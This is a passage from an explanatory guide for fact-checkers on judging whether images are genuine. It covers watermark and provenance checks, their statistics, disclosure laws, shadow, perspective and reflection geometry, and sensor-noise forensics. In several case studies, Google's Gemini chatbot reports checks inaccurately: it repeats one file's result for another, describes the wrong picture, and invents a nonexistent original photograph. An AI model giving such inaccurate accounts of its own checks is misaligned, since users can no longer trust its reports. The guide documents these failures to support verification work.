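These tests counted only visible labels, so a checker who downloads the picture may still find a record inside the file. They also covered only AI-made material, so they don't measure how often a platform displays the record of a genuine, signed photograph. If platforms fail to label between a third and six-sevenths of known AI images from major companies, the lack of a label is weak evidence that a picture is genuine.

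Messaging apps have also begun to show the record. Since September 2026, Google Messages users on Android have been able to press and hold a picture, tap "Info" and look for "How this was made". Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, stresses that the feature shows a file's history but does not determine whether the picture is real.

### What the law requires

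In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires makers of AI generators to mark AI-generated or manipulated output so that software can detect it. Users whom the Act covers must label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, these duties apply from 2 August 2026, with a transition until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. That transition has ended, so the marking duty now covers old generators as well as new ones.

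The code, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, is voluntary and creates no duties beyond those in the Act. Companies that sign it commit to particular ways of marking and labelling, and in return get a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. The code also offers an optional EU icon for labels. By August, 82 companies and organisations had signed the section on marking.

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, as Indicator confirms. It applies to generators accessible in the state with at least a million users, and requires their makers to offer a public tool that detects the generators' output. In August, Indicator and WITNESS examined thirteen companies above that threshold and found no dedicated public tool at seven. A 2025 amendment, Assembly Bill 853, set duties for large platforms from January 2027, including a ban on knowingly stripping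 records of origin. That ban affects checkers' work more directly than the other rules, because so many records disappear at upload.

Despite these laws, a forger can share an unmarked fake by using a generator whose maker ignores the rules, or by deleting the record before posting the image.

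## Check for an invisible watermark

Unlike a signed record, a watermark is embedded in the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot. The most widely used one is SynthID, which Google announced in 2023 and OpenAI adopted in May 2026. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google has put it into more than 180 billion images and videos. Laws that now require makers of AI tools to mark their output should increase that number. Checking for a watermark takes a minute or two and shows only whether a particular company's AI tool processed the file.

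### How the mark gets into the pixels

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), a technical paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describes a watermarking system made of two neural networks. The encoder marks a copy of a finished picture by slightly altering its pixels. The decoder gives any picture a score, which is high if the mark seems to be there. It works without the unmarked original, which a fact-checker wouldn't have.

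A much simpler watermark shows how invisible changes can add up to a clear signal. Suppose a picture has 512×512 pixels, or 262,144 in all, and a secret pattern randomly assigns +1 or −1 to each one. Adding the pattern makes every pixel one step lighter or darker on a scale of 0 to 255, which nobody will notice. To look for the mark, a detector subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel, multiplies the result by the pixel's value in the pattern, and adds up the products. The pattern contributes 1 at every pixel, or 262,144 in total. The scene contributes positive and negative amounts that mostly cancel. If brightness typically varies by 50 steps around its average, the scene's total is usually about 50 × 512, or 25,600.

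Only one unmarked picture in a thousand will therefore reach a sum of about 79,000, so a checker could use that as the threshold. A marked picture passes it easily. But if repeated uploads and filters wipe out three-quarters of the pattern, the sum falls to about 65,000, and the checker will usually miss the faint mark that remains. If someone crops ten pixels from the left edge, the remaining pixels still carry their changes, but they no longer line up with the checker's pattern, so the sum looks like that of an unmarked picture.

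SynthID does not use a fixed pattern like this one. Its networks learn in training which changes to make, and the changes depend on the content of the picture, which makes it harder to lift the mark from one image and put it on another. In training, the researchers adjust both networks to make this quantity as small as possible, on average over many pictures *x*:

ℓ(g(τ(f(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(*x*)), −1)

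Here f is the encoder, g is the decoder, τ is a randomly chosen distortion, and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises the decoder for missing the mark in a distorted marked picture (the right answer is +1), and the second penalises it for finding a mark in a distorted unmarked picture. The encoder is trained on the same penalty, so it learns to make changes that survive distortion. Because the unmarked pictures go through the same distortions, the decoder can't learn to treat compression or cropping as a sign of the mark.

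A stronger watermark is easier to recover, but the encoder must limit how much the marked copy visibly differs from the original. Gowal and colleagues relied mostly on human judgement to assess visible changes, because the usual automatic measures of picture quality missed obvious blemishes. In their comparison of several watermarks, raters looked for flaws in marked and unmarked copies of 1,000 generated images, and SynthID added the fewest. Some pictures, such as a logo in two flat colours, leave little room to hide a mark, and the developers can choose to leave nearly uniform images unmarked.

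The mark can also carry a message, which was 136 bits long in the version the researchers tested. Different messages can stand for different generators or client companies, so one detector can serve all of them. The message is more fragile than the mark. Under the harshest combinations of distortions, the decoder detected the mark in 98% of the images but read only 89% of the message's bits correctly.

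### Setting the threshold

After training, the researchers choose the threshold by running the decoder on a large set of pictures they know are unmarked. For a new picture, they count how many of these scored at least as high, add one, and divide by the size of the set plus one. If the set holds 9,999 pictures and four scored at least as high as the new one, the result is 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%, which is roughly how often an unmarked picture would score that high by chance. If the tool reports a mark only when this figure is 0.1% or less, it will wrongly flag at most one unmarked picture in a thousand. This limit is guaranteed only if the pictures people check resemble those in the set.

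The same calculation with a set of marked pictures shows whether a score is too low for a marked picture. If a score is plausible for both sets or for neither, the software can decline to answer. The help page for Gemini, Google's chatbot, lists three outcomes of this sort. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the result can be unclear when a picture is too simple to hold a watermark or when the AI edit was very small.

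To measure reliability, Gowal and colleagues put SynthID watermarks in 10,000 photographs and applied 30 kinds of distortion, including compression, rotation, filters and added text. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the decoder found the mark in every undistorted picture, in 99.98% of those with distortions of random strength, and in 99.72% of those with each distortion at its harshest. For the best competing watermark, the rates for random and harshest distortions were 90.6% and 83.4%, respectively. At the harshest settings, the competitors did worst on combinations of distortions, where their detection rates ranged from 4% to 56%, and on geometric changes, where they ranged from 15% to 76%. SynthID's rates were 98% and 99.97%.

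Google ran these tests itself, on distortions it chose, using a version it offers to partner companies. Detection is less reliable in ordinary use. EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification service of the European Broadcasting Union, found that Google's checker failed to detect the watermark in a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image.

A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand is low for a newsroom that checks a few pictures a day, but Google's checks in Search, Gemini and the Chrome browser handle more than a million requests daily. If half of those requests were for unmarked files and the rate in the paper applied, about 500 a day would return a false hit. Google may well use a stricter threshold for the public, but with so many checks some false hits are likely, and people will share the surprising ones.

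### What a hit proves

On 7 July 2026, an account on X posted a picture that seemed to show the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support. He had gone into hospital after an emergency call on 14 June and had hardly appeared in public since, so many people were ready to believe it. Payne (2026) ran the picture through OpenAI's tool for the Lead Stories fact-check *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, and the tool found a SynthID watermark. The fact-checking site Snopes also found one. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026) reports that the watermark survived as people took screenshots of the picture and shared them on Reddit and X.

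The hit was strong evidence that an OpenAI tool had processed the picture, because unmarked pictures rarely produce one. The hit alone didn't rule out a real hospital photograph that somebody had sharpened with ChatGPT, but Payne's other observations made that unlikely. The tubes ran into each other without connecting to anything, the machines in the background were misshapen, and the hand in the foreground had no clear detail. Payne also searched for news reports and found none, which is weaker evidence because a leaked photograph could reach X before newspapers.

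In September, Full Fact found the same kind of mark in a supposed photograph of the British home secretary wearing a keffiyeh as a hijab, and attributed that image to OpenAI's tools as well (*AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online*, 2026).

A detected watermark doesn't show whether a picture was generated or only edited, because the encoder marks the finished picture whatever steps came before. The software marks the result whether someone asks a chatbot to invent a riot or to brighten a real photograph of one. In its sample result, Google therefore states only that the file "was made or edited with Google AI", and adds that the file may have changed since. The hidden message has room to record which of the two happened, but the public result doesn't include this, so a checker has to find out from the picture's history, as Lead Stories did with the "Refugees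 welcome here" sign.

This ambiguity makes some disputed results hard to interpret. On 21 October 2026, Full Fact (2026) published an investigation of five images that politicians had shared. Google's detector had flagged all five as "made or edited" with AI, but the people who had posted them denied this. Google then updated the tool.

The denials could be mistaken, because a politician's staff often prepare the pictures, and an ordinary-looking "enhance" button may run an AI model without the user thinking of it as AI. But Google's update suggests that the results needed correcting, or at least rewording. At the false-alarm rate in Google's paper, a checker would expect to go through about 5,000 unmarked photographs to get five false alarms, so that rate is unlikely to explain the results. Either the public tool gave false alarms more often than that, or some AI processing had touched the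 pictures. Either way, "Google's tool flagged it" would have been a poor basis for accusing anyone of faking a photograph.

Someone could also forge a watermark to discredit a genuine photograph. Gowal and colleagues treat this as a serious threat and suggest accepting a hit only if the picture also matches a stored fingerprint of something the company's tools produced. Forgery may not be necessary, since passing the photograph through an AI editor can leave a valid mark. When a hit helps the person the picture embarrasses, a checker should look especially hard for an earlier copy without the mark.

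### Whose checker reads whose mark

Each company's tool recognises only certain marks, so a checker needs several tools. Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone on 7 October 2026, after a trial for journalists and researchers that began in May 2025. The site also detects marks from Google's partners OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. The table's information about the site comes from Constantin, and the rest comes from Google's and OpenAI's help pages and a survey by EBU Spotlight.

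| Checker | Whose AI tools it recognises | What it looks for | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector website | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow | SynthID | Images, video, audio |
| Google's Gemini chatbot | Google only, for watermarks | SynthID and Content Credentials | Images, video, audio |
| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI | SynthID and Content Credentials | Images, audio, PDFs |
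| Meta's checker | Meta, including its Muse Image generator | Content Seal, Meta's own watermark | Images, video, audio |
| TikTok's checker | Apps of its parent company ByteDance, such as TikTok and CapCut | ByteDance's invisible watermarks and Content Credentials | Images, video |

The second row confuses people. OpenAI's pictures carry Google's watermark, but according to Google's help page, Gemini recognises it only in Google's own images. Somebody who asked Gemini about the McConnell picture could have received a negative answer even though the picture carries SynthID. The Detector website is the better choice, although it requires a Google, Apple or ChatGPT account.

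The quality of the upload also matters. Google advises cropping screenshots tightly around the picture and not uploading collages. Gemini allows about ten image checks in 24 hours, so it helps to find the best copy before starting. OpenAI's page can't check video, so some journalists upload still frames instead. A watermark found in one frame is evidence only about that frame, since the rest of the clip may have another origin.

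### Why no hit says little

In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) tried the SynthID Detector on a picture he had made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company. The website found no mark. According to its message, a SynthID partner's AI was "unlikely" to have made the picture, but another company's tool might have, or a partner's tool before the partner adopted the mark. That wording is careful and accurate, but Novak worries that many people will see that there is no watermark and decide that the picture is real.

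Google's help page for Gemini is less carefully worded. It states that if the tool does not detect a watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the picture. It also states that the tool may fail to detect a mark after many alterations, and this second statement is the right one to go by. People have also built tools that they claim can remove SynthID, so a determined forger has more options than an ordinary user who reposts a picture.

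A negative result is weak evidence that a picture is genuine, as some invented figures show. Suppose that a quarter of the fakes in circulation were made with generators from companies whose watermarks a tool can read, and that 90% of those watermarks are still readable. The tool then flags 22.5% of all fakes and finds nothing in the other 77.5%. If it also finds nothing in 99.9% of genuine photographs, a negative result lowers the odds that a picture is fake by only a little over a fifth. If 80% of fakes came from participating companies, the same result would lower the odds by almost three-quarters. Negative results will therefore mean more as more companies take part, but a forger can choose a generator from a company that doesn't.

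A negative result is especially unhelpful to people defending genuine photographs. After the life-support hoax, a real picture of McConnell accompanied a press release, and some people suspected that it was AI-generated too. Finding no watermark could not have shown that it was genuine. PolitiFact instead asked a specialist why the version on McConnell's website cut off most of a newspaper that was visible in the full picture. He thought somebody had cropped it, and the other pictures on the site had the same wide shape.

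### Tests of the makers' own tools

In July 2026, the week Meta launched Muse Image and a preview of its checker, Reuters generated 40 pictures with the new model and uploaded them to the checker, which recognised them all. Reuters then cropped each picture to between a third and a half of its original size, and the checker missed 22 of them (55%). With only 40 pictures, the true miss rate for crops like these could be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. Even 40% is a poor result for a tool that Meta had described as able to cope with cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal.

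People cut away half of a picture whenever they turn a wide photograph into an upright one for a phone. The cropping result also fits Google's comparison of watermarks, in which two systems published by Meta's researchers kept only 76% and about 52% of their marks under the harshest geometric changes. Content Seal may work differently from both, but many watermarks evidently have trouble surviving geometric changes. Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90% of cases would be a great leap from catching none. That is a fair view of watermarking in general, but someone checking a single cropped picture still can't tell whether it is one the tool misses.

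A month later, Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests on the tools that AI companies had published to recognise images from their own generators. This was about as easy as a test could be, since each company knows what it hides in its pictures. Only one tool correctly identified all the images from its own company's generator. Such failures can happen because the generator didn't mark the picture or because the checker can't read a mark that is there, and the person uploading the picture sees the same negative result in both cases.

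### When the chatbot reports the wrong result

Until October 2026, most people could check for Google's watermark only through Google's own products, and the company directed them to Gemini. The chatbot passes the file to the watermark detector and then writes a reply in its own words. Either step can introduce an error, and the user sees only the reply.

On 22 January 2026, Kristi Noem, then US Homeland Security Secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong, who looked composed. Less than an hour later, the official White House account on X posted a version in which she was sobbing. *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes how reporters at The Intercept gave Gemini three files: the White House picture, a cropped and re-saved copy of it, and Noem's photograph. Gemini replied that, according to SynthID, Google's AI had probably generated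 or modified all or part of the first two, and that Noem's appeared to be the original. The Intercept reported that the White House had altered the picture with Google's AI.

A few hours later, a Google spokesperson told the reporters that the company couldn't reproduce the result and asked whether they could. They asked Gemini again, requesting SynthID by name, but its answer didn't mention SynthID and described the White House picture as "an authentic photograph". It also said she looked stoic, which was true only of Noem's version. On a third attempt, less than an hour later, Gemini replied that it had used SynthID and that Google's AI had not made the image. Google never explained the discrepancy.

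The Intercept could not establish whether the first answer had reported a mark that wasn't there or the third had missed a real one. The chatbot is more likely to be at fault than the detector, which performs a fixed calculation and so should give the same file the same score twice in one afternoon unless Google changes the software in between. The second answer was certainly the chatbot's fault, since it left out the test the reporters had requested and described the wrong picture.

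Only the tool used to make the change was uncertain. Noem's photograph showed that somebody had altered the White House version. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the scene, said Levy Armstrong had not been crying. The White House did not dispute the alteration, and a spokesperson responded that "the memes will continue". An article that called the image altered without naming the software would have needed no correction, whatever result Gemini gave next.

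Six months later, Lead Stories found a reproducible error in Gemini's watermark checks, which Schenk (2026) describes in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*. He had Gemini generate a picture of a robot and animate it, then photographed and filmed a human fact-checker with a phone. In each of four separate chats, he uploaded a real file and an AI-made file in turn, asking about a watermark each time. Two chats began with the real file and two with the AI-made one. Every time, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when he asked about the second. It therefore reported watermarks in a real photograph and a real video, and none in a picture and a video that Google's own AI had produced.

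After every question, Gemini briefly showed a notice that it was contacting a verification tool, so users had no reason to suspect that the answer was about another file. Schenk's colleagues got the same result with other pictures and videos. On 16 July 2026, Google told Lead Stories that it had released a fix worldwide, and Lead Stories' tests appeared to confirm it. The fault doesn't obviously explain the Levy Armstrong answers, since Gemini's first reply there did distinguish between the files. Both cases show that a wrong answer from a chatbot is poor evidence that the watermark has failed.

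The chatbot can also add something false to a correct result. Novak gave Gemini a picture he had made with Google's AI of Donald Trump and Texas attorney general Ken Paxton posing on a golf course with Grimace, a purple McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly replied that AI had generated or edited the picture, but then claimed that the original photograph, without Grimace, was taken in March 2024 at Trump's golf club in West Palm Beach. Novak could find no such photograph, and when he asked Gemini for it, the chatbot sent him to a picture of the two men shaking hands. Its false claim presented a wholly generated scene as a real photograph with one addition, and the watermark can't distinguish between the two.

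The SynthID Detector website avoids these problems by showing the detector's result without a conversation. Someone who uses Gemini should start a new chat for each file, ask only about the watermark, and ignore anything else in the reply. It also helps to save the file, the exact question and a screenshot of the answer. Google repeatedly asked The Intercept for the wording that had produced the first result, but the reporters had not kept it.

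## Examine the scene for things that could not be photographed

If a picture has no earlier copy, signed record or watermark, the checker has to judge the scene itself. A camera records only what was in front of it, so a strap that merges into a jacket or a shadow that no light could cast suggests that a person or program made part of the picture. Anyone can look for these errors, and testing shadows and perspective takes only a ruler or a drawing program. Unlike the fainter traces in the pixels, these errors survive shrinking and recompression.

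### Hands, lettering and skin

The best-known signs of an AI image are extra fingers, garbled lettering and waxy skin. Farid's *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections* explains that AI generators learn statistical patterns from a large set of real pictures, whereas in ordinary computer graphics an artist builds the scene, lights and virtual camera in three dimensions. Early generators therefore had no rule that a hand has five fingers. The number of visible fingers varies in photographs because hands may be gripping, folded or half hidden, so a program that had mostly learned what tends to appear beside a finger could easily add another. Small errors matter even more in lettering, because they can turn a letter into nonsense. In a latent diffusion model, a line of small print may also be only one or two cells high in the compressed code, so the decoder has to infer its shape.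 Waxy skin probably comes partly from the many retouched portraits in the training data.

Newer generators rarely make these mistakes. GIJN notes that malformed hands helped to expose the fake 2023 pictures of Donald Trump being arrested, but by 2025 the leading generators drew hands well, and their makers had worked specifically on lettering. Its guide describes an experienced fact-checker who declared an AI image authentic because a hand had five fingers. The absence of such errors, like a missing watermark, is now weak evidence that a picture is genuine.

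A visible error is still evidence, as the nonsense leaflets in the altered Sarah Pochin picture were. But it shows only that something went wrong in that part of the picture. The garbled placards in John Swinney's photograph, for example, came from an edit to a picture of a real event.

Viewers also tend to look for errors in bodies, although errors in objects are more common. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) examined 218 pictures that had fooled more than a fifth of viewers. In 59% of them, it found objects that could not work or that nobody would make that way, such as a guitar with slack strings or a lopsided tennis racket. Errors in bodies appeared in 51%, and visible violations of physics in 9%. When viewers explained their suspicions, 61% of their comments mentioned bodies and 21% mentioned objects.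 Errors in objects also take longer to see. When viewers had unlimited time instead of one second, their accuracy rose by 18 percentage points on pictures with errors in objects, compared with 11 points on pictures with errors in bodies or style.

Following each strap, chain and cable from one end to the other can help expose a fake. In the fake image of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, half of the chain that should have held his crucifix was missing. Knowledge of the subject helps too. One of the pictures in Kamali and colleagues' set showed Ukrainian servicemen in white shirts and hats that are not usually part of their uniform.

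### The shadow test

A point on a shadow, the matching point on the object that casts it, and the light all lie on one straight line. A camera without lens distortion keeps straight lines straight, so the three also line up in the photograph. In *Photo Forensics* (2015), Farid turns this into a test. The checker picks a sharply defined point on a shadow, such as the tip of a post's shadow, draws a line from it through the top of the post, and extends the line beyond the edge of the picture. If one light casts all the shadows, these lines all meet at the point where the light would appear if the frame were large enough.

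Here is an invented example, a sunny street in a photograph 1,200 pixels wide and 800 high. Positions count from the bottom left corner.

| Object | Tip of shadow | Top of object | Line through both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signpost | (100, 300) | (300, 600) | *y* = 1.5*x* + 150 |
| Lamp post | (600, 300) | (700, 700) | *y* = 4*x* − 2100 |
| Woman | (950, 250) | (1000, 500) | *y* = 5*x* − 4500 |

The lines for the two posts meet where 1.5*x* + 150 = 4*x* − 2100, which gives *x* = 900 and *y* = 1500, so the sun would be 700 pixels above the top edge of the picture. At that height the woman's line is at *x* = 1200, and its closest distance to the sun is about 294 pixels. If she had stood there, the tip of her shadow would have been near (1025, 250), to the right of her head instead of the left.

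Three lines can show that something is wrong but not which object doesn't belong, because any two lines that aren't parallel cross somewhere. If the line for a fourth object, such as a bollard, also passes through (900, 1500), the woman is the one that doesn't belong.

Few viewers would notice this fake, because all three shadows fall towards the lower left. GIJN's guide tells reporters to check that all shadows point in the same direction. By that rule, the fake would pass and a genuine photograph, with the posts' shadows falling left and the woman's falling right, would fail. Shadows that are parallel on the ground fan out in a picture, as railway tracks do.

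Nobody marks points perfectly, and errors grow as the lines get longer. The woman's two marks are about 255 pixels apart, and her line runs nearly four times that distance beyond them before it passes the sun. If the mark on her shadow is 5 pixels off, the line shifts by almost 20 pixels at the sun. If all six marks in the table were 5 pixels off in the worst possible directions, her line could miss the crossing point by about 75 pixels. It misses by 294, so errors of that size can't explain it, though they could have explained a miss of 50.

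### When the matching point is uncertain

When the edge of a roof casts a long shadow, it is often unclear which point on the edge matches a given point on the shadow. Kee, O'Brien and Farid (2013) solved this in *Exposing photo manipulation with inconsistent shadows* by drawing a wedge instead of a line. The wedge starts at the shadow point and is wide enough to cover every part of the object that could have cast it. The light must lie inside every wedge. A position *x* is on the inner side of a wedge's edge if *n* · (*x* − *p*) ≥ 0, where *p* is a point on the edge and *n* is an arrow at right angles to it, pointing inwards. A computer looks for an *x* that satisfies all these conditions at once, and if none exists, the shadows conflict.

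A single wedge rules out few light positions. In simulated scenes, a light placed at random satisfied one condition 73% of the time, five conditions 10% of the time and twenty conditions 1% of the time. Kee and colleagues also simulated about a million composite pictures whose parts had different lighting. To catch 80% of them, the two light directions had to differ by 100 degrees with ten conditions, 35 degrees with twenty and 10 degrees with fifty. The method never rejected a genuine scene, but these simulations used correct marks, and a person may mark a photograph incorrectly.

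Passing the test doesn't prove that a picture is genuine. Kee and colleagues altered the shadow of a toy robot by sliding it along the correct lines, and the altered picture passed. The test is more useful for defending a photograph against a specific accusation. Conspiracy theorists have long claimed that the shadows in a 1969 picture of the Moon landing are impossible, but the researchers found a region for the light source that satisfied all eleven conditions they drew on the picture.

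### What breaks the shadow test

The shadow test fails when a scene has several lights, because the lines drawn from shadows through the objects that cast them meet at a different point for each light. The checker can usually recognize such a scene because each object casts more than one shadow. Indoors, the checker can compare only objects that clearly share a light. An overcast sky leaves no usable shadows.

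Wide lenses can bend straight lines, especially near the edges of the frame. If a door frame or the side of a building bulges, the checker has to correct the distortion with software first or skip the test. When the lines are almost parallel, a tiny marking error moves their crossing point a long way, so wedges are safer than relying on the exact point.

The test still works on curved or sloping ground, although such ground is a common explanation for odd shadows. The line from the shadow through the object to the light is straight even if the shadow bends up a wall. If the light is behind the photographer, the lines meet in the lower half of the picture or below it. This looks strange, but Farid warns that it is not evidence of forgery.

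### Parallel lines and reflections

Lines that are parallel in the scene and recede from the camera meet at one point in the picture, called the vanishing point. The reason is simple. A camera shows a point at position (*X*, *Y*, *Z*), where *Z* is its distance in front of the lens, at (*fX*/*Z*, *fY*/*Z*), where *f* is the focal length. Somebody who walks a distance *t* along a straight line in direction (*a*, *b*, *c*) therefore appears at

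(*f*(*X* + *ta*)/(*Z* + *tc*), *f*(*Y* + *tb*)/(*Z* + *tc*)),

which gets ever closer to (*fa*/*c*, *fb*/*c*) as *t* grows. The starting point has dropped out, so all lines in the same direction head for the same place. If *c* is zero, the lines run parallel to the sensor and stay parallel in the picture.

The checker extends edges that must be parallel in reality, such as the top and bottom of a row of windows, and sees whether the lines meet at one point. Hand-drawn lines never meet perfectly, so Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, uses the point *v* that minimizes the sum of (*nᵢ* · (*v* − *pᵢ*))². Each term is the squared distance from *v* to one line, where *pᵢ* is a point marked on the line and *nᵢ* is an arrow of length 1 at right angles to it. Small distances may come from marking errors or lens distortion, but large ones probably mean that the scene is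 impossible.

A building seen from its corner has one vanishing point for each of the two visible walls, and a third for its vertical edges if the photographer tilted the camera. GIJN's guide treats several vanishing points on one structure as an AI error, but that rule would wrongly flag most photographs of street corners. The correct check compares only lines that run in the same direction, which should share a vanishing point. Horizontal lines that run in different directions have different vanishing points, but these must all fall on the horizon. The check also requires edges that are parallel in the real place, and those of an old house may not be.

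The same construction works for flat mirrors, still water and windows. A line from any object to its reflection is perpendicular to the mirror, so all such lines are parallel in the scene and must converge in the picture. The checker draws a line from the tip of a nose to its reflection, another from a shirt button to its reflection, and so on. *Exposing photo manipulation with inconsistent reflections* introduced this test to detect forgery by hand. The test does not work on curved surfaces such as car bodies, which bend the lines.

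### Whether current generators still fail

Farid tried these tests on OpenAI's DALL·E 2 in 2022. In all 25 pictures of cubes on a sunny pavement, the shadows were inconsistent with a single light. In 25 pictures of kitchens, the lines of the floor tiles met correctly to within a few pixels, but the worktop had a vanishing point that didn't fit the floor. Of 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur in front of a mirror, 22 had reflections that were obviously wrong.

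Generators have since become far more convincing, but the lighting in their images has not clearly become more accurate. In *Shedding Light*, Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) started with photographs of rooms that contained a matte grey ball, covered the ball with a flat disc, and had 16 image models replace it with a shaded ball. The shading on the new ball implies a direction for the light. The typical (median) error in that direction ranged from 11 degrees for the best model to 35 for the worst. The best model came out in November 2024, and newer models from the same company did worse.

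Earlier research suggests that people start to notice lighting errors in real scenes at 30 to 40 degrees, so viewers would miss most of these mistakes. The shadow test might miss them too unless the picture has dozens of usable points. In Kee and colleagues' simulations, catching a 10-degree difference took about fifty conditions, though the two studies measure angles differently. Giroux and colleagues tested shading on simple balls in rooms with one light, so a model could do better or worse on cast shadows in a crowd.

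Reflections seem a better place to look for errors. *OmniPhys* (2026) tested twelve generators, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, on 1,551 prompts about everyday physics, and reflection was a weak point for every type of model. Perspective is a less certain guide. *ControlVP* (2025) reports that models such as Stable Diffusion often miss vanishing points, particularly in pictures of buildings, but it also provides a tool that corrects them. A forger who knows the tests can use such tools, or choose a scene with no mirrors and a cloudy sky.

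### How well people do by eye

Kamali and colleagues ran the largest of the recent experiments, with more than 50,000 visitors to a website. In the main phase, people correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of genuine photographs. Their accuracy on AI images rose from 72% after one second of viewing to 82% after twenty, while their accuracy on genuine photographs stopped improving at about 77% after five seconds.

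The AI images came from 2024 generators, and the researchers kept the 450 most convincing out of more than 3,000, just as a forger would pick the best result. When they reran 39 of their prompts and kept every result, the hand-picked images were more convincing than 84% of the new ones.

*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used a harder test. It matched real web photographs of men and women with pictures from a newer generator, Midjourney v7, and kept only the most realistic, for a total of 120 images. The 165 participants judged 20 at a time and were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Most were recruited through personal and professional networks, so they probably knew more about AI than the general public. But the image set was small, showed only people and was difficult by design, so the 54% figure applies to the hardest cases and not to all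 the images in a news feed.

Microsoft's 2025 online quiz falls between the two. According to Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements, and 62% were right, though accuracy varied widely between types of picture. Each person judged alone. None of these experiments provided the caption, the account that posted the picture or the chance to search, which a real checker would use first.

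### Whether a crowd does better

Elmas studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit group whose members debate whether pictures and videos are real. In some posts, the poster knows the answer and tells only a bot, which withholds it for twelve hours. The bot also turns the comments into a score for how strongly the group suspects AI. Elmas compared the score with the answer for 285 posts and found that the group was right on 72.3%.

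The group flagged 95 of 119 AI items (80%), but also 55 of 166 real ones (33%). The odds that it would wrongly flag a real item rose by about 16% a month over the year. Photographs were the hardest category. Only 37% of these uploaders revealed whether their item was AI-generated, and people tend to post puzzling items, so the error rates may not apply to ordinary pictures.

The members' arguments help explain the false alarms. About 70% of the comments that gave reasons pointed to something visible, such as an odd hand or a blurred background, and only 4% cited an outside source, such as an earlier copy. Outside sources appeared in 21% of the bot's summaries of whole discussions, however, because one good source could settle an argument. The group's rules discourage giving away answers, so members may be better at searching than these figures suggest. Commenters who mentioned their own expertise,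 such as nurses or horse owners, argued for "real" more often than the others.

### Whether training helps

There is some evidence that training and experience help people spot AI-generated images. Elmas cites a 2025 experiment in which people who had learned the typical flaws of AI-generated faces, or how software generates such faces, did better than untrained people. Those faces came from StyleGAN, an older type of generator, so the result may not hold for newer ones. *Human vs. AI* (2024) found that people with more experience of viewing and making AI images were better at spotting them, though people who were already good at this may be more drawn to AI images. Pavão's participants improved only slightly when they repeated the test.

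Reddit users with practice at doubting images became more suspicious but no more accurate overall, which shows the risk of training people only to find faults. Teaching geometry may work better because a colleague can check each line. Kee and colleagues gave five people with no experience of shadow analysis an hour's instruction and then a faked photograph. All five found the inconsistency, in half an hour on average. One had drawn an incorrect condition, but he agreed it was wrong when the researchers discussed it with him and then completed the analysis correctly.

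## Examine the file for traces of editing

An edited image may contain traces of the editing in its pixels even if every shadow is right. A camera processes the whole frame the same way, with one sensor, one method of filling in missing colours and one round of compression, so an examiner looks for a part of the picture that differs from the rest. These differences are usually too faint to see, so the examiner needs software to detect them in the best copy available.

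### The sensor's fixed pattern

An area that lacks the sensor's fixed pattern may have come from somewhere else. *A novel framework for image forgery localization* (2013) starts from a simplified model of a photograph, which in the usual notation is:

I = I₀ + I₀K + Θ

Here I is the recorded picture, I₀ is the picture a perfect sensor would have recorded, K is the sensor's pattern, and Θ is all other noise. The equation applies to each pixel separately. If K is 0.01 at one pixel, the recorded value there is 1% too high. This adds 2 brightness levels where the true brightness is 200 and 0.1 where it is 10, and the other noise easily hides both.

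The examiner therefore estimates K from many photographs by the same camera. Software smooths each picture to get a nearly noise-free version, D, and subtracts D from the picture to get the noise, R. *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (Loison, Bammey and colleagues, 2026) combines the pictures with a standard formula, K = Σ(R × D) / Σ(D²). Suppose three pictures have smoothed values of 200, 100 and 20 at one pixel, and noise of +3, 0 and +1. The estimate is 620 / 50,400, or about 0.012. Averaging the three ratios of noise to brightness would give 0.022, mostly because of the dark picture, whose noise is largely chance. The formula gives bright pictures more weight because they carry more of the pattern.

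To find an edit, the software extracts the noise from the suspect picture and slides a small window across it. At each position it measures how well the noise correlates with the pattern that the camera should have left there. In a window of 64×64 pixels, chance typically produces a correlation of about ±0.016 (1 divided by the square root of 4,096). If the untouched parts of the picture reach 0.05, an area where the pattern is missing stands out. In a window of 16×16 pixels, chance produces about ±0.06, so the test can miss a small change, such as a new number on a distant licence plate.

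*Camera-based Image Forgery Localization using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) warns of false alarms in dark, uniform and heavily textured areas. The camera's noise pattern is weak in dark areas, and in textured ones the smoothing step leaves some detail from the scene in the extracted noise. A black coat or a hedge can therefore look as if it was inserted into the photo.

Verdoliva (2020), in *Media Forensics and DeepFakes*, calls the method extremely powerful because it detects every kind of edit equally well, but it requires the camera or many photographs taken with it. That rules it out for most viral pictures. It suits a photographer who wants to defend a picture and can supply twenty others from the same camera. Even then, the file must be close to the original, since cropping misaligns the pattern and shrinking blurs it away.

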